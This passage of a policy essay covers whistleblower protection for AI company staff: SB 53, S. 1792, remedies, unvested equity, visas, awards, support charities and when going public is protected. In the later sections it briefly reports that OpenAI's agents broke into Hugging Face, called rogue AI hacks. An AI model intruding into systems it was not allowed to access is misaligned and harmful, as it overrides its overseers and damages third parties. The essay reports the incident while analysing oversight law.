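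California uses this test for its general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). The ruling made such claims harder for employers to defend against, according to the law firm Seyfarth's guide to Californian employment law, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). SB 53 uses the same test for catastrophic-risk reports, and S. 1792 adopts it from the aviation whistleblower law.

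The test matters most when the company holds the evidence. If the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could show that they had made protected reports and that the reports contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need strong evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

A law can also help employees with the first step of a retaliation case. Since 2024, the California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), or SB 497, has created a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected act, though the employer can rebut it. The presumption covers reports under section 1102.5, in chapter 5 of the relevant part of the Labor Code, but doesn't mention chapter 5.1, which contains SB 53's protections (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107*, 2025). An engineer who reports that the company broke its safety framework therefore benefits from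 the presumption, but a colleague who reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule probably doesn't. The legislature could fix this by adding chapter 5.1 to the presumption.

Gitau and colleagues want the same presumption in S. 1792. The presumption's main drawback is its arbitrary 90-day limit. An employer can wait until day 91 to retaliate, while a safety researcher who raises concerns every month is always inside the period, so the company would have to justify any action against that person. The EU Whistleblower Directive has no such limit. Once someone shows that they made a report and then suffered a disadvantage, the employer has to prove that it had a justified reason.

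### What a successful claimant gets

Under S. 1792, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department didn't reach a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court. An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the pay they lost, with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Gitau and colleagues read the bill as giving the employee six years after the retaliation to sue, or three years after learning the important facts, whichever is later, with an absolute limit of ten years.

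Reinstatement works better in a large company than on a small research team, where colleagues can leave a returning researcher out of meetings and withhold access to the newest model. Many people will prefer money, so the size of the payment matters more than the right to return.

Early protection matters just as much. An injunction is a court order that can keep someone in their job, or put them back in it, while the case continues. SB 53 requires a court to grant appropriate temporary relief when there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The court must also consider whether the dismissal is frightening other employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the order, but the company can still discipline the person for unrelated conduct.

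The aviation procedures that S. 1792 adopts let the Labor Department order preliminary reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause. Gitau and colleagues are therefore a little too harsh when they criticise the bill for offering relief only after the employee has won. But courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce preliminary reinstatement orders under similar laws, so explicit wording like California's would be safer.

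Penalties are the weakest part of American law on AI whistleblowing. A California employer that retaliates owes each affected employee up to $10,000 per violation. LawAI contrasts this with the $1 million cap for other violations of SB 53. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the law's threshold for a large developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. S. 1792 has no separate penalty.

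Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, or up to $5 million for the same company. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime for the managers responsible, with up to five years in prison if the report concerned a serious public danger. They expect the threat of prosecution to matter more than actual prosecutions. The proposed fine seems proportionate. Prison is harder to justify because motives are usually difficult to establish in these cases, and it could make managers afraid to remove a safety researcher who is bad at the job.

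| Tool | California's general law | SB 53 | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing contracts | Bans rules and policies that stop reports | Bans making or enforcing them | Makes them unenforceable | Makes them unenforceable |
| Forced arbitration | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Contributing-factor test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| 90-day presumption | Yes | Probably not | No | Not mentioned |
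| Reinstatement | Yes | Through an injunction | Yes | Yes |
| Lost pay | Once | As damages | Twice | Twice |
| Injunction during the case | Yes | Yes | Not explicit | Not mentioned |
| Penalty for retaliation | Up to $10,000, paid to the employee | No new penalty | None | Not mentioned |
| Explicit protection of equity or visas | No | No | No | Not mentioned |

*"Not mentioned" refers to the sponsors' summary of the draft. The amendment to the defence bill closely follows S. 1792.*

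The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office describes the draft's remedies, and Sayidali and colleagues describe its rules on contracts and arbitration. The summary mentions protection only for reports that a company violated federal AI law, so these remedies may not be available to someone who reports a danger that no rule covers.

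### Unvested equity

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or similar rights, which usually vest over several years. According to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues, engineers at Anthropic have a median total pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. A dismissed employee normally loses whatever hasn't vested. Even vested shares can be hard to sell, because staff at a private company often have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises and whose terms it controls. OpenAI's exit terms put Daniel Kokotajlo's vested equity at risk too.

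It is unclear how much of this a whistleblower could recover. S. 1792 doubles "back pay" but does not specify whether that includes shares that would have vested. Courts have sometimes awarded compensation for lost stock options but have also called such losses speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California appeals court held that options are not wages.

An engineer on median pay who is out of work for two years loses about $1.1 million in cash and equity, of which between $480,000 and $620,000 is cash. If a court doubled only the cash, the engineer would receive between $960,000 and $1.25 million, which is roughly what they had lost, without the extra payment that the law appears to promise. If the court counted equity too, the doubled figure would be about $2.2 million.

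Gitau and colleagues propose adding equity and "equity-like compensation" to the definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues propose that the law list taking back equity as a form of retaliation. Both changes are worth making, since the first covers future earnings and the second covers shares the employee already has.

A company could fairly object that doubling equity would produce enormous payments. A senior researcher who lost $20 million of unvested shares could claim $40 million, and nobody knows what a private company's shares will be worth when they vest. A legislator could avoid both problems by doubling only the cash pay and requiring the company to hand over the lost shares without doubling them, so the court wouldn't have to guess a price. The law should also require the company to let the whistleblower take part in tender offers on the same terms as everyone else. Tender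 offers will matter less once companies are listed, because staff can then sell on the stock market, but a listing doesn't help people who lose unvested shares.

### Employer-sponsored visas

Many people who work at American AI companies hold visas that depend on their employer, most commonly the H-1B. If the job ends, an H-1B holder generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Dismissal can also set back years of progress towards permanent residence and uproot a family.

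None of the AI laws or bills directly addresses whistleblowers on work visas, and their procedures can take longer than immigration deadlines allow. Under S. 1792, an employee may have to wait 180 days before going to court. A dismissed visa holder could have to leave the United States four months before that and pursue the case from abroad. Injunctions under SB 53 help a little, because a court order that keeps someone in their job also preserves the basis for their visa, but California can't issue visas or work permits.

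Gitau and colleagues propose a federal remedy modelled on an earlier immigration bill, the POWER Act. Withdrawing or failing to renew a worker's visa petition because of a protected report would count as retaliation. A worker who credibly showed that this had happened would get permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. The protection would begin with the complaint, since waiting for a verdict would take too long to help someone with 60 days left.

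People might file weak complaints in order to stay. To guard against this, the proposal requires documents that show the report and what the employer did afterwards. Ganz and Koch would protect the worker if there is reasonable cause to believe that the reported conduct took place. That might exclude someone whose report was reasonable but wrong. Officials could instead give a few months' protection to workers who make a credible case that their employer retaliated, and extend it once they find reasonable cause to believe so.

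People who report from abroad need a different kind of support. Beri and Baker suggest offering S visas to foreigners with information about matters such as chip smuggling. The United States reserves these visas for people who help law enforcement with criminal and terrorism cases, so they wouldn't suit most AI safety reports.

### What reporting might cost an engineer

A simple calculation shows how these tools work together:

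Expected loss = chance of retaliation × (loss − chance of recovery × amount recovered)

In this example, an engineer would lose $2 million in pay and equity if the company retaliated. The 60% chance of retaliation in the first three rows is from the middle of Beri and Baker's range and may be too high for an ordinary report.

| Situation | Chance of retaliation | Chance of recovery | Amount recovered | Expected loss |
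|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60% | None | None | $1.2 million |
| Weak remedy | 60% | 30% | $1 million | $1.02 million |
| Strong remedy | 60% | 60% | $2.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Weak remedy, identity better protected | 30% | 30% | $1 million | $0.51 million |
| No remedy, 2013 survey rate | 21% | None | None | $0.42 million |

*Illustrative figures. They leave out legal costs, stress, delay and any award.*

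The weak remedy reduces the engineer's expected loss by only 15%, so a law that seems adequate can still have almost no effect on the engineer's decision. Halving the chance of retaliation, for instance by keeping the engineer's identity secret, reduces the expected loss far more.

The strong remedy pays the engineer $2.5 million for a loss of $2 million, but only if the engineer wins, which happens 60% of the time. At those odds, the award would have to be about $3.3 million for the engineer to break even on average. One purpose of doubling back pay is to make up for the cases that deserving people lose.

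Even with the strong remedy, the engineer has a 24% chance of suffering retaliation and recovering nothing, which the average doesn't show. Someone with a mortgage and a family may care more about that risk than about the expected loss of $0.3 million. An early injunction is valuable because it reduces this loss before the case is decided.

### Awards

A whistleblower award gives the whistleblower a share of the resulting penalty. The SEC pays 10–30%. Beri and Baker recommend a similar share for AI, or a larger one if penalties are modest, because AI staff give up unusually lucrative careers. Julie Menin's bill in New York City would share fines with whistleblowers, but neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 provides for awards.

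There is fair evidence that paying people brings in more reports. A 2023 review of experiments by Wallmeier, which Beri and Baker cite, found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. In real cases, Dyck and his co-authors found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in American health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, a federal law often lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of the money it recovers. The comparison also provides some evidence about the quality of reports, because the study tried to exclude frivolous accusations. But it isn't conclusive, because health care differs from other industries in many ways.

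Some people worry that paying whistleblowers will weaken their moral motives for reporting. Beri and Baker say the experiments on this conflict, but the pharmaceutical whistleblowers who stood to gain from their lawsuits still gave mainly moral reasons for reporting.

False reports are a more practical problem. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the SEC's whistleblower office has 30 to 50 staff, which works out to between 500 and 830 tips per person in fiscal year 2024. Someone who files a false report is paid only if investigators believe it and a penalty follows, so the main harm is the time staff spend reading it. False reports would be more dangerous if they often succeeded, because a company that expected fines whether or not it obeyed the law would have less reason to obey it.

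Awards can also tempt people to delay reporting, because a share of the penalty is worth more if the violation continues and the penalty grows. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. It also treats someone who reports internally and then comes to the SEC within 120 days as having reported on the earlier date, so they don't lose priority by telling the company first. An AI programme could copy both rules.

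Awards drawn from penalties may not pay for the most useful AI warnings, which come before a dangerous model's release. If the company then fixes the problem, there may be no violation and no penalty to share. An employee who waits until the model has hurt people could earn much more. Awards also wouldn't cover a danger that breaks no rule. Transparency International U.S. (2025) opposed giving up state AI laws in exchange for federal whistleblower protection for a related reason, that employees would then have few AI laws whose violation they could report.

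Penalties under the existing laws are often too small to fund a large award. A 10–30% share of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is at most about six months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. If the SEC's threshold for awards applied, someone who reported a single violation would receive nothing.

The engineer with the weak remedy faces an expected loss of $1.02 million. With a one-in-ten chance of receiving an award, the engineer would need an award of $10.2 million to offset that loss. If awards were 30% of the penalty, the penalty would have to be $34 million. The Great American AI Act draft would allow fines of up to $1 million a day, so a five-week violation could support an award of that size, but the draft's summary mentions no awards. In the EU, the largest fines could support awards much bigger than anyone would need to offset their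 losses, so a programme there would have to cap them.

A government could also pay for reports without raising penalties, by setting up a fund financed by fees on large developers. The fund would pay a fixed sum when the recipient body confirms that a report led a company to correct a serious danger. That sum could be two years' pay for the median engineer, or about $1.1 million. The fund could pay the full amount for a warning received before release and less for a later one, which would reverse the incentive to wait. Officials would sometimes misjudge how serious a danger was, but they already make that judgement when they decide which reports to investigate.

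Either kind of programme has to decide whether safety staff can claim rewards. Beri and Baker suggest that people with a duty to find wrongdoing, such as auditors, may not need the full reward. A company could also reasonably object to the state rewarding a researcher for finding dangers that the company already pays them to find. But excluding safety staff would leave out the people who know most. They could qualify only if the company had received their warning and failed to deal with it. This would reward them for going beyond their job and let the company avoid the payment by dealing with the warning.

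## Providing independent advice and rules for going public

Remedies and awards help only someone who has decided to report. Before deciding, the engineer who saw a company switch to an easier biological-weapons test may not know whether the switch was reasonable, whether the law protects a report about it, how to ask anyone safely, or who would pay for a lawyer. OAISIS (2024), now the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), warned that even turning to friends or approaching outside experts directly can be unsafe for people bound by nondisclosure agreements. A few charities try to help people at this stage.

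### Finding out whether a concern is sound

AIWI launched a service in December 2024 for employees who want an expert's view without revealing anything confidential. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion* page, the employee submits a question without naming themselves or their employer, using Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. AIWI helps refine the question, recruits independent experts and passes their answers back. It deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

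AIWI illustrates this with Tom, a fictional employee whose company doesn't publish its safety tests. Tom starts by asking whether his lab should publish them. With AIWI's help, he asks instead how any lab should decide and what leading labs have done, and he gets answers about three weeks later.

The rewording protects Tom, but it also limits what the experts can tell him. The engineer could ask when one biological-weapons test can fairly replace another, but couldn't describe the two tests. An expert could supply a standard, but the engineer would have to apply it alone. AIWI also warns that answers can take several weeks and that it may not find an expert at all. The company plans to release the model in three weeks, so the engineer might not get an answer in time.

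A lawyer can get a more specific answer from technical experts. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* page points out that lawyers can consult them under attorney-client privilege, which generally keeps the conversation out of later lawsuits. The lawyer would still have to judge how much confidential material an outside expert could lawfully see.

Companies benefit from this kind of advice too. *Launching Third Opinion*, the service's announcement, argues that people may leak a concern just to find out whether it is justified. An expert who explains that a worrying result is normal can prevent a false alarm.

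### Legal advice, secure communication and money

An employee should see a lawyer before reporting even to a manager, because legal protection can depend on who receives the report first. Only some conversations are privileged. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, warns that conversations with AIWI are not, and asks people to leave out the details of their concern. According to Outten & Golden, conversations with a chatbot are not privileged either, and the other side may be able to obtain them in a lawsuit. AI staff may be especially prone to confiding in a chatbot, and anyone who uses their own employer's chatbot also leaves a record on the employer's servers.

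The basic rule for secure communication is to avoid work devices and networks. Psst, a nonprofit that supports insiders in technology companies and government, warns that even one workplace app on a personal phone can expose the phone's owner to monitoring. AIWI suggests that whistleblowers disguise their writing style with a language model that runs on their own computer. People who approach the press can send tips to 67 newsrooms through a secure system from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, according to its *2025 Impact Report*.

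AIWI estimates that legal fees in retaliation cases commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000. In a clear securities case, a lawyer may work for a share of the client's whistleblower award. A warning about a dangerous model may lead to no award, so employees at AI companies have a greater need for grants or free lawyers. AIWI's "defense grants" page refers people to three organisations but offers no money of its own.

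| | LASST | Psst | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it helps | AI insiders and their supporters | Tech insiders | Whistleblowers in tech, health care, business and government |
| Where | United States | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Free legal advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fees of outside lawyers | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Living costs, security, counselling | No | Yes | Yes, but not long-term living costs |

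*Based on AIWI's descriptions. Each organisation decides case by case.*

The Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) fund can also pay for technical consultants when a legal case needs them, according to AIWI's *LASST* page. This makes it the best match for the engineer. But the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* entry marked the fund "Inactive" in April 2026, while AIWI continued to list it. Psst is still raising money for a longer-term legal defence fund, according to its website. Anyone counting on a grant should confirm that the money exists before reporting.

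### Matching people with the same concern

Psst also tries to connect insiders who each see part of a danger without knowing of one another, as happened with the Boeing whistleblowers. An insider can deposit a concern in its online "Safe". Psst encrypts the text but leaves the company's name and the area of work readable, so that its staff can look for related deposits. The insider can ask for a lawyer immediately or only if someone else deposits a similar concern. For immediate requests, Psst aims to arrange a lawyer within five days. It contacts people with matching concerns separately and doesn't tell them who the others are. They can later decide to act together.

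Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* calls this an "information escrow", which holds reports until there are enough to release together. In August 2025, Psst's employees were still matching reports themselves while developing an algorithm to do it, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*.

Matching works badly for secrets that few people know. Suppose the engineer and four others know about the switched test, and each of the others has an independent 10% chance of making a deposit. If the engineer makes one, the chance of a match is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With 19 others, it rises to about 86%. An unmatched deposit also does nothing to delay the release. The Safe is better suited to a pattern that many employees each see part of, such as several teams skipping tests. Anyone with an urgent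 concern should ask for the lawyer immediately.

### Capacity and funding

The Signals Network, an American charity founded in 2017, publishes the clearest figures. It received 556 requests for help in 2025, 268% more than the year before, and directly supported 79 people, according to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026). Only one of the 79 cases became public. Some requests may have fallen outside the charity's remit, so the gap between requests and people supported doesn't show how many people went without help they needed.

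The Signals Network's budget for the year to June 2026 was $738,000, including $105,000 for the non-staff costs of its whistleblower protection programme. That $105,000 is about $1,300 for each person it supported in 2025, and a single retaliation case at the top of AIWI's range would use up almost two years of this funding. The Signals Network (2025) told its supporters that it had considered cutting the programme during 2025 even as requests surged.

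Some older charities handle more cases. According to AIWI, Protect, in the United Kingdom, handles about 3,000 a year, and the Government Accountability Project has helped more than 8,000 whistleblowers over four decades. Most of these organisations have no AI specialists, so AIWI offers to supply technical guidance, but its website lists only ten people, three of them volunteers. Neither AIWI nor Psst appears to have published how many insiders it has advised, so outsiders can't tell whether AI employees use their services.

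AIWI says on its *Support Us* page that it relies solely on donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists recommended grants of $251,000 for AIWI, under its old name, and $150,000 for LASST, $50,000 of it dependent on matching donations. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk and was an early investor in Anthropic. The Signals Network's donors include the MacArthur Foundation, the Knight Foundation, *The New York Times* and the Future of Life Institute, which also grades AI companies.

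A company could use these donors to portray the advice as partisan, and an Anthropic employee might wonder whether Tallinn's investment in the company influences the advice. Neither concern shows that the advice is biased. The charities could address both by publishing a list of all their funders and promising that no donor learns anything about a case.

### When the law protects going public

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects a person who publishes information about a breach of EU law in any of three situations:

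- they have reported to a public authority, which took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or because the authority is involved.

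A person who meets these conditions can reveal trade secrets if they reasonably believe this is necessary to expose the breach. If the engineer worked in Paris, the three-month wait would be too long, so protection would probably depend on showing an imminent danger, and a court might later disagree about how imminent it was. The switch would also have to breach EU law, most likely the AI Act.

American law offers staff of private AI companies nothing comparable. SB 53, California's general whistleblower law and S. 1792 all specify who can receive a protected report, and none includes journalists. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. An engineer in San Francisco who gives a reporter the test records could lose the job and face a lawsuit, even if everything in them is true. Someone who resigns and then states a general opinion, as Jacob Coxon did, takes a smaller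 legal risk because they reveal no secrets.

Some of the strongest advocates of AI whistleblower laws would leave this gap open. Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure of urgent or grave dangers and of wrongdoing that nobody fixes, but they don't recommend it for the United States because it would be "unprecedented" there. That is an overstatement, because the Whistleblower Protection Act can protect federal employees who speak to the press, unless the information is classified or a law forbids its release. Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief, won her case over remarks to a newspaper. Extending such protection to employees of private companies would still be a large change.

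The other reason is tactical. To meet companies' objections about trade secrets, Wilson and colleagues would let employees disclose them to the authorities but keep it illegal to disclose them to the public. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed a letter that supported whistleblower protections, provided those protections safeguard trade secrets. Two of the five people who wrote the proposal worked at Psst, which helps insiders take stories to journalists, so they were willing to leave some of Psst's own clients unprotected. The compromise makes sense if a broader bill would fail, but it leaves employees with no protected option when an authority ignores them.

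### Whether to warn the public

Public warnings can force a response when private ones have failed. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, disclosed that the company's Copilot Designer image generator produced harmful pictures from innocent requests. According to AIWI, press coverage and attention from regulators and the Senate followed, and Microsoft blocked some prompts and improved its filters. Jones still worked at Microsoft when AIWI described the case. A journalist wrote in Transformer that almost all the whistleblowers he had worked with had first tried an official channel and failed. In AIWI's survey of AI staff, one employee thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel.

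The case against publication is stronger for AI than for most industries. A published account of a dangerous capability could expose trade secrets and also help someone reproduce the capability, and nobody can withdraw the account once it is online.

The public also can't check many claims. Anyone with access to Copilot Designer could repeat Jones's experiments, but nobody outside a company can test a model it hasn't released. If the company denies the claim, readers have to decide whom to trust. Repeated warnings that prove wrong or can't be confirmed will make people less likely to believe a correct one.

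Under the philosopher Richard De George's well-known test, an employee may go public only if the harm is serious and they have told a superior and exhausted the internal channels. De George thought that going public becomes a duty only if the employee also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to expect that publication will bring about a change. The test is a sensible default, but it fits the engineer's case poorly because three weeks may be too short to exhaust every channel, and the engineer should never publish the most convincing document, the model's answers.

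If the engineer reveals the model's name, the name and date of the original test, and the planned release date, a legislator or regulator would know exactly which records to demand. Revealing the prompts and the model's answers would add little to the warning and could help someone build a weapon. A journalist can improve the account by finding a second source and asking the company for a response. Amber Scorah, co-founder of Psst, told the Columbia Journalism Review that Psst takes stories to reporters who specialise in the subject once the stories are more developed than an ordinary tip.

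An American legislature could protect public warnings of this limited kind. The law could cover employees who reasonably believe there is a serious danger, if they have reported it to an authority and received no answer, or if the danger is too close to wait for the authority. It could exclude any information that would help someone misuse a model, and any trade secret that isn't necessary to the warning. Some employees would misjudge these limits and lose protection, so employees would need a lawyer's advice before going public. The rule would also give authorities a reason to answer reports on time, since a late answer would free the employee to speak publicly.

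### What charities cannot do

Charities are well placed to advise people before they report a concern. They aren't trying to win a case, so they can advise someone to wait or to drop the matter, and a person who distrusts both the company and the government may still talk to them. They can also find lawyers, pay bills and put people with similar concerns in touch with each other. But only a public authority can make a company hand over its records, order it to delay a release or enforce a ban on retaliation.

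Charities that advise whistleblowers most need governments for funding. The EU Directive requires member states to make free, independent advice available to whistleblowers, and allows those states to offer financial and psychological support. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority, a public body, keeps its advisers separate from its investigators, so people can ask a question without starting a case. An American government could create a similar separation by giving charities multi-year grants and letting them decide whom to help.

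Only legislators can close the gap that limits Third Opinion. They could approve a small group of independent technical advisers, bind them to secrecy, and extend trade secret immunity to employees who consult them in confidence about a possible danger. The engineer could then show an expert both tests and get an answer before the release.

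## Ordering the reforms and measuring whether they work

Some reforms depend on others. The money for awards has to come from penalties or a fund, and penalties require duties that a company can breach. A tip about hidden records is of little use to an investigator who can't demand them. Employees will trust a channel only once they have seen what happened to people who used it, which requires finished cases and published results. But a recipient body can start taking reports before it has strong powers, and those reports may persuade legislators to grant it those powers.

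### What can happen within a year

Several useful steps need no new law. An AI company could publish its whistleblowing policy within weeks and write to former staff to release them from non-disparagement terms. California's Attorney General could name a small team to read AI reports. British ministers could add the AI Security Institute to the official list of recipients by order, without an Act of Parliament.

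A legal ban on contract terms that silence staff would bind unwilling companies, but it takes longer. Most bills that California passes in 2027 will take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent. A state that buys AI services could move faster by refusing to buy from companies that silence their staff.

Only legislators can protect people who report dangers that break no rule, or let the recipient of a report order a company to preserve evidence. California is the most likely place for such changes. In November 2026 Governor Newsom recommended independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised quick action in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges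 January Action* (2026). Lawmakers then introduced 21 AI measures on the first day of the new session.

One of them, Assembly Bill 1, would lower SB 53's casualty threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, as Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports. If the new number also applies to the law's whistleblower section, it would remove much of the guesswork for an employee deciding whether to report. Lawmakers would still need to extend that section's protections to contractors and to employees outside risk roles.

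| Reform | What it needs first | Earliest realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| Published policies; letters releasing former staff from silencing terms | A company's decision | Early 2027 |
| A named team at an existing authority | A mandate that already covers AI | During 2027 |
| State protection for danger reports; power to preserve evidence | A state law | January 2028 in California, sooner for an urgent bill |
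| Access to court despite an arbitration clause; protection for visa holders | An act of Congress | Unknown |
| Awards | Large penalties or a fund | Once either exists |
| Agreed technical standards; staff trust | Finished cases and published results | Several years |

The item in the last row takes the longest because legislators can't supply it. Congress created the SEC's award programme in 2010, and the agency paid its first award, of about $50,000, two years later.

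### Protection first or rules first

A legislature could protect reports of serious danger now and write safety rules as evidence comes in, or it could write the rules first and then protect people who report breaches of them.

Writing the rules first has advantages. A court can more easily judge whether someone broke a rule than whether something is dangerous. Also, if the first reports change nothing, people may permanently lose trust in the channel.

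California has tried something close to this. An expert group advising the state recommended protecting good-faith reports even when they don't concern violations of law, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative welcomed the recommendation. The legislature passed a narrower law, SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face, and the state said that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced Assembly Bill 1, says it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met that threshold. A warning about the intrusion would also have fallen short of the law's threshold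 for protecting whistleblowers.

New York, by contrast, has protected people who report dangers in any industry since 2022, before its AI rules take effect in 2027. No public case appears to have tested that protection on an AI danger, so its results are unknown.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 AI employees a year see a serious danger that breaks no rule, and whistleblower protection leads a quarter of them to tell an authority. The authority has no rule to enforce, but it persuades the company to fix one in five of the reported dangers. If protection arrives two years before the rules, it produces ten extra reports. Two of them lead to fixes, and the other eight employees have taken a risk and seen no result.

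Those eight are the strongest argument against protecting people first, though the authority can reduce the harm by telling them beforehand what it can't do. But legislators could learn from all ten reports which rules are missing, the kind of evidence Singer and colleagues want SB 53 to produce. Protection should therefore come first, unless Congress offers it only in exchange for overriding the state safety duties that employees could report companies for breaching.

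### Whether reform has to wait for a disaster

Sayidali and colleagues argue that the United States passed its financial whistleblower laws only after catastrophes and had to fix them later, and that Congress can do better with AI.

The history of finance fits their account. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman about the company's accounting. Within days a lawyer advised Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron went bankrupt that December, and in July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud and required the boards' audit committees to accept anonymous complaints about accounting.

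The whistleblower protections in Sarbanes-Oxley looked strong but worked badly. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the legal scholar Richard Moberly found that only 3.6% of whistleblowers won at the first stage of the process during the law's first three years. He blamed this partly on officials and judges who read the protections too narrowly. Congress had also given the investigations to the federal workplace safety agency, which knew little about securities fraud.

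Congress repaired the law in 2010, after another financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act doubled the time employees had to file a complaint, from 90 days to 180, stopped employers from forcing these disputes into arbitration, and created the SEC's awards. The SEC banned silencing agreements in 2011 but didn't enforce the ban until 2015.

Legislators sometimes protect whistleblowers before a disaster happens. In November 1978, almost five months before the accident at Three Mile Island, Congress protected nuclear workers who reported safety problems. California also passed SB 53 before any AI disaster.

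The claim about repairs has better support. In 1984 a federal appeals court ruled that the nuclear law didn't cover workers who had complained only inside their company, and Congress didn't amend the law to cover them until 1992. California is reopening SB 53 less than a year after it took effect. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face breach, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

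Sarbanes-Oxley and the nuclear law each had a known weakness that went unfixed for eight years. An AI law could shorten that delay by requiring a public review after two years, covering how many people claimed protection, how many won and why the others lost.

### What incident reports would miss

If companies had to disclose dangers themselves, fewer employees would need to risk their jobs. But American law contains no general duty to report dangerous behaviour by a model that hasn't yet caused concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella explain, so a company that sees something alarming in a test may not have to tell anyone. Existing rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and state laws cover leaks of personal data. A Senate bill of October 2026 would fill part of the gap by creating reporting requirements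 for large AI contractors that supply the military, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

Even a broad duty to report incidents depends on the company to decide that one has happened. When the engineer's company switched to an easier biological-weapons test, it recorded a pass and so had nothing to report. An employee can also see the decisions that keep incidents from coming to light, such as leaving a test unmonitored.

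Outsiders can sometimes notice that a document is missing, but it usually takes someone who knows what happened to notice that a published one is false. As an example of missing documents, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by not publishing risk assessments it had promised, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

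Incident reporting and whistleblowing work best together, because an employee can report a company that fails to disclose an incident it is legally required to disclose.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has shown how far an authority can get once an incident is public. He didn't need an insider to learn of the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face had disclosed it. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had made deceptive safety claims, as AP reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

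### What embedded evaluators would miss

Embedded evaluators come closer to seeing what employees see. Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-like access in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company said it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

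These evaluators can examine material that most employees never see together, such as several teams' tests. They also don't depend on the company for a salary or a visa. But they are too few to attend every meeting, and an employee may know what managers said before the evaluators arrived. The evaluators may also not examine a danger outside the agreed scope. In the engineer's case, a three-week delay would push their findings past the model's release.

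An insider can tell evaluators where to look, and they can then check the claim themselves. But American whistleblower laws mostly don't protect staff who talk to evaluators, so staff can do so safely only if the evaluation agreement lets them answer questions without fear of discipline.

### What the White House accord would miss

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers that it asks companies to set up:

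- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government is keeping its self-regulatory approach.

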